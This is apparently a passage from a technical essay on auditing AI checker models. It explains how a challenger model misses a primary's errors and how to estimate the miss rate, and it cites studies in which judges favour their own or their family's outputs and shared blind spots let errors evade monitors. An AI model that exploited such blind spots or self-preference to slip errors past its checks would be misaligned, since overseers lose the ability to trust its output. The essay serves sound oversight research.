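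One grader's counts are not enough to estimate how many errors that grader missed. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that a low count could mean few defects or a poor inspector, and that using two independent inspectors makes it possible to tell which. Suppose two people grade the same 1,200 passed outputs. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The first grader found 15 of the second's 18 errors, or 83%, which suggests that the first grader's 20 errors are about 83% of the total. The total is then about 24, one more than the 23 on the combined lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

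The method assumes that the graders miss errors independently. If the same errors are hard for both graders, their findings will mostly overlap, and the method will underestimate the total number of errors.

Graders will also be unable to decide some cases. Dropping these from the audit would remove many of the hardest outputs, where the challenger is most likely to have erred, so reporting a range is safer. If graders could not decide on a further 12 passed outputs in the worked example, β would be 31% if all 12 were right and 40% if all were wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

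### Why graders should not have help from a related model

Grading is slow, so an organisation may want to give its graders an AI assistant. An assistant from the same family as the challenger can hide the errors that the audit is meant to find.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes how mistakes in the reference standard distort a system's measured accuracy. They usually make the system look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the system's own mistakes, but make it look better than it is if the two have a strong enough tendency to occur on the same cases.

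*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of how large this effect can be. The test under study detects 80% of true cases, and the reference test detects only 50%. If the tests miss cases independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80%. But with a correlation of 0.4 between them among the true cases, the test under study appears to detect 96%. Of 100 true cases, the reference test detects 50, and the test under study detects 48 of those. It detects only 32 of the other 50, but the comparison excludes those 50 cases because the reference test missed them. If the cases were wrong outputs and the reference test were a grader with a related assistant, a challenger with a miss rate of 20% would appear to miss only 4%.

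This depends on how much graders rely on the assistant, and several experiments suggest they rely on it heavily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions on 12 of the 40 test cases, so the exact figures may not carry over to real tools.

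*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how model suggestions affect human labelling. In the study, 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People who received suggestions often adopted them, which shifted the overall pattern of labels. They were generally more confident but no faster. The models scored significantly higher when evaluated against these labels. The task was subjective, and graders may resist bad suggestions more when an output is plainly right or wrong. But a grader checking whether a contract contains a clause will still be influenced by an assistant's suggestion of where to look.

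In the worked example, graders who followed an assistant with the challenger's blind spots might overlook 18 of the 24 errors in the passed sample. The estimate of β would then be 10%, and nothing in the audit's results would look suspicious.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. The model identified some examples that people had overlooked. Graders in an audit could also record their judgements before consulting a model from an unrelated family, and the auditor could keep both their initial and final judgements to see how much the model changed them. Any errors found with the model's help still need checking against the source material.

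### Using a model to reduce the number of labels

A model can also contribute without influencing the graders. People label a small random sample, a model judges many more outputs, and the labels correct the model's mistakes. There are two main ways to do this.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978. Doctors call the share of true cases that a test detects its sensitivity, and the share of healthy people that it correctly clears its specificity. For a challenger, these are 1 − β and 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The challenger's flags consist of caught errors and false alarms:

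flag rate = q × (1 − β) + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the primary's error rate gives:

q = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − β − false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, this is (6% − 1.9%) ÷ (100% − 30.9% − 1.9%), or 6.1%, the same as the audit's direct estimate. If the flag rate rose to 8% the following month, the formula would give a q of about 9% without any new labels.

That result would hold only if the challenger's error rates had stayed the same. The formula takes β as an input, so it can't estimate it. If β had risen, the flag rate could have stayed at 6% while the primary got worse.

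Lee and colleagues also calculate how many labels the correction needs. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Using a small pilot to find whether the judge is less reliable on right or wrong answers, and then dividing the labels unequally between the two, makes the interval narrower still.

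The other method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the model's average verdict directly. It can help estimate β if an additional model (the helper) judges the passed outputs. The challenger can't be the helper because it gave all of these outputs the same verdict. Suppose the helper marks 3.0% of the unaudited passed outputs as wrong. In the audited sample, it marks 2.8% as wrong and the graders mark 2.0%, so the helper's rate is 0.8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 3.0% − 0.8% = 2.2%.

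This estimate is unbiased however poor the helper is, because the graders judged a random sample without its assistance. A helper that shares the challenger's blind spots will find few of the escaped errors, so it will save few labels, but it won't hide those errors as it could if it assisted the graders. Lee and colleagues show that methods like this one can become biased if the labelled sample comes from a different mix of cases, whereas the Rogan and Gladen correction stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A fresh random sample from the same month avoids this problem.

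The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the helper's verdicts and the graders'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). The table shows this limit for three hypothetical helpers in the worked example, where 2% of the 1,200 passed outputs are wrong.

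| Escaped errors the helper detects | Right outputs the helper flags | Most labels that 1,200 could be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 1,290 |
| 50% | 1% | 1,580 |
| 90% | 1% | 2,820 |

The challenger has already passed all of these errors, so finding half of them would be a strong result for another model. Even at that detection rate, a 5% false-alarm rate removes almost all the benefit.

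Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can save at most half of the labels if it is no more accurate than the model it judges. In the example, 98% of the passed outputs are right, so a helper would have to agree with the graders on more than 98% of them to save more than half of the labels. The first helper in the table agrees on 94%, and the last on almost 99%.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving, since a helper that accepted every passed output would reach 98% agreement. Dorner and colleagues tested real models on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. The gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, and was often far smaller, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Having the judge give a probability instead helped somewhat.

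The limit can be higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with sudoku, or when an organisation has enough data to train a specialised judge. For example, if the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model it judges, the labels could in principle be worth up to ten times as many labels.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also counted the cost of running the judge. They asked whether using people's labels to calibrate a judge, with the Rogan and Gladen correction, would take fewer labels than grading a random sample of answers. Eight models answered questions from two exam benchmarks, one of text questions and one that included images, and each model judged the answers of the other seven. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels in only six of the 56 pairs on the text benchmark and in none on the image benchmark.

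A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well as Sonnet. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct grading would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge.

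For the six pairs that saved labels, Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label at which the saving would cover the cost of running the judge. This break-even price was $0.09 for the best pair, between $0.34 and $0.80 for three others, and $4.33 and $21.55 for the last two. An expert's judgement on a contract or a medical summary could easily cost more than any of these. But the calculation assumes that the organisation already has the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration. When errors are rare, finding enough wrong answers would take extra labels.

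A judge can make the estimate worse in this study but never does in Dorner and colleagues' analysis, because the two methods use the graders' labels differently. The Rogan and Gladen correction uses them only to measure the judge, and a judge that barely separates right from wrong magnifies any error in that measurement. The method that Dorner and colleagues study includes the labels directly in the estimate and gives the judge less weight when it is uninformative. In practice, the organisation has to estimate that weight too, which adds some uncertainty when labels are few.

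For most audits of passed outputs, a helper offers a modest saving at best. An organisation starting out can do without one and add it later, once it can use its labels to check how well the helper's verdicts match the graders'.

### Random and targeted audits

A random audit finds few errors for the effort. In the worked example, graders read 50 passed outputs for every error they find. A targeted audit instead gives graders the outputs that a score ranks as most likely to be wrong, so that they find more errors and can correct them before anyone relies on the outputs.

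Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared two such scores for mathematics answers from three open models, on two collections of problems. One was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked to judge whether its own answer was correct. The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations during that judgement. With 5% of the answers reviewed, the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's own score, with a median of 7.4.

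The probe needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't provide. It also worked less well when trained on one collection and used on the other, although other settings changed at the same time. Gulati and Wunder recommend validating such a score on labelled outputs, and again after any change to the model, the data or how the organisation runs it.

They also derive what a targeted review achieves for the outputs that nobody reviews:

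remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of outputs reviewed)

Suppose reviewers in the worked example read the most suspicious 5% of the passed outputs, or 4,700, and these contain 30% of the escaped errors. They would find 564 errors, and the error rate among the unreviewed outputs would fall from 2% to 2% × 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.5%. A random review of the same size would find about 94 errors and leave that rate at 2%.

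But the targeted review alone isn't enough to estimate how many errors remain. Of the 4,700 outputs, 12% were wrong, and applying that rate to all 94,000 would give 11,280 escaped errors instead of 1,880. The opposite mistake is to assume that high suspicion scores cover most of the errors. If the scores come from a model that shares the challenger's blind spots, the errors both models miss will get low scores, and a targeted review may never reach them.

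An auditor can combine the two approaches by sampling suspicious outputs at a higher rate and weighting the results. The estimate stays unbiased even if the score is poor, as long as the selection within each group is random. But an auditor can easily oversample the suspicious group. If graders split their 1,200 audits equally between the suspicious 4,700 outputs and the other 89,300, they would find about 81 errors instead of 24, but the margin of error on the monthly total would rise from about 750 errors to 870, because each audited output from the larger group would represent about 149 outputs. In Farahat's audit, a single reading could represent 300 postings, and the largest group of unflagged postings accounted for most of the uncertainty.

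Choi and colleagues found the same effect when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels split equally across the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced the typical error to 2.5 points. Plain random sampling would have been off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than ignoring the confidence scores.

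How to divide reviewing effort between random and targeted audits depends on the purpose. To estimate β, most of the effort should go into the large group of outputs that nobody suspects. To correct errors or collect examples for improving the challenger, it should go into the outputs that the score marks as suspect. An organisation that wants both can set aside a fixed number of random audits each month and spend the rest of its reviewing time on targeted ones. The estimate of β should exclude errors found in targeted reviews unless the auditor recorded each output's chance of selection.

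## Telling a shared blind spot from a weak challenger

In the last section's audit example, the challenger missed 31% of the primary's errors. There are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The challenger may be weak or lenient and miss errors from any model. The primary's errors may be hard for any checker to see. Or the challenger may be especially likely to miss this primary's errors, which is a shared blind spot.

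A fair comparison between the challenger and another model uses a sample of all the primary's errors, including those the challenger caught, taken from an answer key or a random audit. Testing the other model only on the errors that escaped the challenger nearly always makes the challenger look bad, because it missed all of them by definition. An equally able checker would catch many of these errors, and so might the same challenger on a second attempt.

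### The crossed comparison

A crossed comparison adds an outsider, which is a second checker about as capable as the challenger, and an unrelated primary that does the same tasks. Both checkers judge the wrong outputs of both primaries, using the same prompt and without being told which model wrote each output. The figures below are invented.

| | Challenger misses | Outsider misses | Difference |
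| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The primary's errors | 31% | 18% | 13 points |
| The unrelated primary's errors | 17% | 19% | −2 points |

excess due to the pairing = (31 − 18) − (17 − 19) = 15 points

The second row compares the two checkers when neither has a connection to the model it is checking. The challenger does 2 points better there, so it would be expected to miss about 16% of the primary's errors. It missed 31%, and the extra 15 points come from the pairing.

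Neither row nor column is enough alone. The next table shows how the same 31% would look under each explanation.

| Explanation | Primary's errors (challenger / outsider) | Unrelated primary's errors (challenger / outsider) | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak or lenient challenger | 31% / 18% | 30% / 17% | 0 points |
| Errors hard for any checker | 31% / 30% | 18% / 17% | 0 points |
| Overlap with this primary | 31% / 18% | 17% / 19% | 15 points |

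Someone who compared the two checkers only on the primary's errors would see 31% against 18% in both the first and last cases, so they could easily replace a weak challenger with an equally weak one from another developer.

With 200 errors from each primary, the 95% margin on the excess is about 11 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 26. A single miss rate of 31% from 200 errors has a margin of about 6 points, but the excess combines four such rates and collects the uncertainty of each. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,000 errors per primary. (This calculation treats the four rates as unrelated. Both checkers judge the same errors, and if they tend to miss the same ones, the real margin is somewhat smaller.)

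At the audit example's error rate of 6.1%, finding 200 errors means grading about 3,300 outputs from each primary, so it usually takes less work to get errors from tasks with an answer key. If an audit sampled flagged and passed outputs at different rates, its errors also need their weights here, which widens the margin.

The outsider must be unrelated to both primaries. Suppose it came from the same family as the unrelated primary, and so missed 29% of that model's errors instead of 19%. The excess would then be 25 points, 10 of which would have nothing to do with the organisation's own pair. Choosing an outsider from a different developer does not guarantee that it is unrelated, since the Google and Writer models gave almost identical wrong answers. Averaging the results of two or three outsiders makes it less likely that one odd choice decides the outcome.

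### Leniency and difficulty can imitate overlap

Subtracting the second row removes a difference in leniency only if leniency adds the same number of points to both rows. It often doesn't, because the extra errors a lenient checker misses are mostly ones that were already close to its threshold.

The crossed comparison can show an excess even when neither checker has any connection to either primary. For example, one checker might miss 2.3% of the unrelated primary's errors, which are easy, and 15.9% of the primary's, which are subtle. If a second checker has the same ability but its threshold for objecting is half a standard deviation higher, the standard signal-detection model predicts that it will miss 6.7% and 30.9%. The comparison then gives (30.9 − 15.9) − (6.7 − 2.3), an excess of nearly 11 points.

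The remedy is to compare the checkers at equal false-alarm rates. Each checker scores how likely an output is to be wrong, and the tester sets the two cut-offs so that both checkers flag the same share of correct outputs, say 2%. Repeating the calculation with odds, the ratio of missed errors to caught ones, also helps. In the main example, the challenger's odds of missing an error are 2.0 times the outsider's on the primary's errors and 0.9 times on the unrelated primary's errors, so the pairing multiplies the odds by about 2.3. In the example with no overlap, the same calculation gives 0.8, which means the pairing lowers the odds. I would not trust an excess that appears in percentage points but disappears in odds.

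The tester should record false alarms separately for each primary. If the challenger flags unusually few of a primary's outputs, both right and wrong, it under-flags that primary's work in general, and a stricter cut-off for that primary may catch some of the missed errors. If the challenger misses unusually many errors but flags right outputs at the usual rate, it can't distinguish those errors from correct work, and changing the cut-off won't fix the problem.

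Difficulty also needs to be controlled for, because the two primaries may fail on different tasks. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing a judge's votes on the same questions. Earlier studies asked a judge to choose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model, and counted votes for its own answer as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model. The judge often voted for that too. Across 16 models and nine datasets, difficulty with the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

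Some of the effect remained. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Among six Qwen2.5 judges on the same requests, the remaining effect was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest and rose to 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The increase with size fits Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models accept more of their own wrong answers.

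Matching by question can also remove too much, because it keeps only the questions that both primaries got wrong. This drops the errors that only the organisation's own primary makes, which are the most likely to reflect something specific to its model family. If both primaries give the same wrong answer, the challenger has no basis for treating them differently. The matched result probably understates any overlap, and the unmatched result may overstate it, so a tester should report both.

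### Crossed comparisons on real models

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets and then check their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, which general leniency alone could have explained. Each model therefore also judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them, and a statistical model separated each checker's leniency from how hard each model's errors were to detect.

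All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than this leniency and difficulty could explain, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a checker that would accept 50% of comparable errors from other models would accept 70% to 90% of its own. The smallest effect is about as large as the one in the invented example. But these were small models checking themselves, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is for two different models from one family.

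Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied model families directly, though they measured preference instead of missed errors. Judges from four open families chose between pairs of answers from those families, and no judge saw its own answers. The results depended on the direction of comparison. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed to favour its family by 16 points and Yi seemed not to favour its own at all, but these scores mostly tracked how good each family's answers were (r = 0.95). When they instead compared the judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4.

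That second comparison is enough in a contest, because every judge has the same number of votes and so can't be more generous overall than another. But a challenger can pass everything, so comparing miss rates also requires the second primary.

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether people preferred the answers that same-family judges favoured. Adding human verdicts to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Each judge's familiarity with the text explained more of the effect than the human verdicts did. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%.

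Two studies of more recent models show that raw and controlled comparisons can give very different results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' raw scores for their own work ranged from 1.09 points above their scores for others' work (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points below (a small Qwen model). The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) held the answer fixed and found clear self-preference on medical questions. When eight models ranked one another's answers, each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer.

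### Having the challenger answer the questions itself

A crossed comparison takes some work to set up. A quicker screening test is to give the primary and the challenger the same questions, without showing either the other's answers, and count how often both get the same question wrong. This needs an answer key but no verdicts from the challenger, so an organisation can run it on a dozen candidates before choosing one.

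Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and both wrong on 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to right-or-wrong marks, expresses the difference on a scale where 0 means independence. With error rates q₁ and q₂:

φ = (share both wrong − q₁ × q₂) ÷ √(q₁ × (1 − q₁) × q₂ × (1 − q₂))

Here this is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.33.

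Error consistency uses the same marks but counts every question on which the two models are both right or both wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The models are both right on 84% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 88%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 81% + 1% = 82%. The observed agreement is 6 points above that, out of a possible 18, which again gives 0.33. The two measures always match when the models are equally accurate.

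Neither measure considers what the wrong answers were. For multiple-choice questions and short answers, the rate of identical wrong answers does so directly. If the two models chose the same wrong option on three of every four questions that both got wrong, the rate is 75%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined this idea with error consistency in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar:

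observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the tester assigns a probability of 1 to the option it chose. With four options, the example pair then has an observed agreement of 84% + 3% = 87%, an expected agreement of 81.3%, and a CAPA of 0.30. If the two models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.14, while phi and error consistency would stay at 0.33.

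| Measure | Example pair | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi coefficient | 0.33 | Tasks with only a pass or fail, such as code tests |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | The same tasks, when comparing with published figures |
| Identical wrong answers | 75% | Multiple-choice questions and short answers |
| CAPA | 0.30 | Multiple-choice questions, ideally with probabilities |

All four measures give the same value if the two models are swapped, but an organisation only cares how the challenger does on the questions the primary gets wrong. Suppose the primary is 95% accurate, the challenger is 80% accurate, and the challenger is wrong on every question that the primary gets wrong. Phi is 0.46 and error consistency is 0.35, which look moderate even though the challenger has the right answer to none of the questions the primary misses. A tester should therefore also report the share of the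 primary's errors on which the challenger is wrong, which is 100% here and 40% in the earlier example.

A positive value also doesn't establish a shared blind spot. Geirhos and colleagues read values above zero as a sign of similar strategies, but differences in difficulty between questions produce them too. In the earlier example explaining Eckhardt and Lee's result, the two models had nothing in common except the task. Each failed on 5.9% of inputs and they failed together on 2.5%, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.39, higher than the 0.33 above. The value is useful when compared with those for the primary paired with each of several outsiders on the same questions.

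Tempting wrong options can also make models' errors match. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which may reflect the questions more than any particular pair of models. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the answers of all the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. They had 38 models answer each question five times, which also helps separate a model's consistent mistakes from its occasional ones. Their correction still uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't remove the effect of some questions being harder than others.

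A more basic limit is that a challenger's own answers may not show how well it checks another model's. Checking can be easier than answering, as with sudoku, so a challenger may catch an error on a question it would have got wrong. It may also accept a persuasive wrong answer to a question it would have got right. High overlap in answers is a good reason to run the crossed comparison before relying on a challenger, but low overlap doesn't justify skipping it.

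### Similarity and judges' verdicts

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity measured in this way predicts how a judge grades another model's work. They used 8,707 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro that also made sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question with and without the options. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA similarity between each model and each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

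Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is expected, since the judges were fairly capable and other capable models resemble them more than weak ones do. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. In a regression that included both similarity and accuracy, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with scores 4 to 12 percentage points higher at the same accuracy.

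This is the broadest evidence that similarity itself affects verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about missed errors, because a judge's score counts every answer it accepts, right or wrong. A judge might score a similar model higher partly because it accepts more of that model's right answers, which would be a benefit.

The control for accuracy is also imperfect. Goel and colleagues had five judges mark the free-text answers against the answer key, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well compared with their multiple-choice results. Three of the nine judges were Qwen2.5 models and two were Gemma 2 models, so some of the apparent favouritism may be credit for correct answers that the multiple-choice scores didn't reflect.

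The study's opening example has this problem. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Qwen2.5-7B may have done better in free text than its multiple-choice score suggests.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. In a separate experiment, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the pair's errors had been less similar before training (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling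 for the accuracy gap). An organisation that trains its primary on the verdicts of a similar challenger may therefore miss more errors and improve the primary more slowly.

All of these results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, and Goel and colleagues describe that as an open problem.

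### Estimating unseen errors from two checkers

The last section used capture-recapture to estimate how many errors two human graders had both missed. Applying it to the challenger and a second AI checker instead would require people only to confirm the errors that the checkers flag.

Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this version of the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it in 1975. Suppose a text contains e errors. One proofreader finds a share p of them, so a = p × e, and another finds a share q, so b = q × e. If they work independently, the number found by both is c = p × q × e. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels the unknown shares:

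e = a × b ÷ c

Klazar proves that this estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the proofreaders are independent, but two AI checkers are unlikely to be independent.

Suppose there are 200 errors and each checker finds 120, with 100 found by both. The estimated total is 120 × 120 ÷ 100 = 144. Together the checkers found 140 different errors, so only 4 seem to remain, when 60 do. Independent checkers that each found 120 would have 72 in common, and the formula would give the correct total of 200.

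These figures could arise if neither checker can detect 56 of the errors and each independently finds five-sixths of the other 144. The formula then gives exactly 144. The 56 undetectable errors don't affect a, b or c, so the calculation can't reveal them, even though they are the errors a test for shared blind spots is meant to find.

Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture*, note that dependence is common in practice and propose a model that allows for it. Any such correction needs extra information or assumptions, because the checkers supply only three counts (found by the first only, by the second only, and by both) and there are four unknowns: the total, the two detection rates and the strength of the dependence.

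The estimate can still be useful as a warning. Overlap makes it too low, so if it is far above the number of errors found, many errors probably remain. For the same reason, a low estimate is weak evidence that few remain. People also need to confirm the flagged errors before counting them, because false alarms that only one checker raises would push the estimate up.

### Agreement without ground truth

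Two models' answers alone can't show how much their errors overlap. Suppose they answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and agree on 900. One model must be wrong on each of the other 100, and suppose each is wrong on 50. If all 900 shared answers are right, the models have no errors in common, and the phi coefficient between their errors is −0.05. If 40 of the shared answers are wrong, each model has 90 errors and phi is 0.39. The models could give the same answers in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking whether some of the 900 shared answers are correct.

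High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but no less accurate. GPT models and two of three Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so agreement between models from different developers is not a safe substitute for an answer key. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

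Disagreement is more useful because it points to possible errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the words were according to the second model. They evaluated this measure by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On general-knowledge exam questions, this chance averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 when they used the first model's own uncertainty instead.

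The signal was strongest when the first model was wrong and the second would have answered correctly. With one pair of similarly accurate models on a trivia test, its score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty still scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to verifiers that share the first model's gaps in knowledge. Disagreement can help choose outputs for review, but it misses errors that both models share.

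Low agreement doesn't establish a good challenger either, since one that flags outputs at random will often disagree with the primary.

Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared wrong answers from writing alone. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, because texts with many patterns in common take less space when compressed together than separately. Models whose texts had less in common also gave fewer identical wrong answers on separate exams, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was consistent across ten exams but weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. The method might help narrow a list of candidate challengers, but even the least similar pairs chose the same wrong answers more often than the study's chance baseline.

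## How updates to the two models change what gets missed

A miss rate measured on one version of a primary and challenger may not hold for the next. β depends on which errors the primary makes, so updating the primary can change it even if the challenger stays the same. β can rise because a better primary makes subtler errors, or because training removes the errors the challenger catches and leaves the ones it misses.

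### Better primaries make subtler errors

In the school mathematics experiment described earlier, Rajput and colleagues found that β rose from 12% (95% interval 8–17%) to 55% (44–66%) as the primary grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters the differences were within the noise, so β seems to level off.

A larger model also gets fewer problems wrong, and those it still gets wrong are probably harder, which could account for some of the rise. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. To partly control for difficulty, they calculated miss rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain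 part of that gap. But nearly all the checkers missed a larger share of the errors from stronger models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts.

Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution read well.

Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models. A stronger primary model can therefore reduce flags in three ways: it makes fewer errors, its errors are harder to detect, and its correct work causes fewer false alarms. An organisation that counts only flags will see all three as improvement, even though the second means that a larger share of errors is missed.

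A stronger challenger helps in some cases. On Rajput and colleagues' hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter primary, far more than the two stronger challengers did. Rajput and colleagues object that one of these, GPT-4.1, flagged so many answers that it used up the saving a cheap primary is meant to provide. However, it flagged 92 of the 200 answers, and their figures imply that about 74 of those flags were justified. Even a perfect challenger would have flagged 78 answers, so most of the cost came from the primary's high error rate.

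Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger challenger helped much less when the primary was also strong. In those cases, GPT-4o improved results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. This probably differs from the GPT-4.1 result because GPT-4.1 was far more capable than the primary it checked, while GPT-4o had no such lead over the strongest models Zhou and colleagues tested.

### When training removes only the errors that the challenger catches

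An organisation may train its primary on the outputs that the challenger flags, pairing each one with a corrected version. Errors that the challenger passes never enter the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the challenger caught 70 errors and missed 30. Suppose that training cuts the caught errors to 10 but leaves the missed errors and the false-alarm rate unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
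| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught errors | 70 | 10 |
| Escaped errors | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms | 70 | 75 |
| All flags | 140 | 85 |
| Primary's error rate, q | 10% | 4% |
| Miss rate, β | 30% | 75% |
| Escaped errors as a share of outputs | 3% | 3% |

β is now 30 ÷ (10 + 30) = 75%, although the challenger would still give the same verdict on any given output. Flags have fallen by 39%, so the system looks healthier. The primary really is better, since it makes fewer than half as many errors, but just as many errors escape as before. The old miss rate has also become misleading. A team that still believed β was 30% would conclude from the 10 caught errors that about 4 had escaped, when 30 had.

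Training may remove some of the missed errors too, because a model that learns to avoid one mistake can improve on related ones. If it removes a share r of the caught errors and a share s of the missed ones:

new β = β × (1 − s) ÷ [β × (1 − s) + (1 − β) × (1 − r)]

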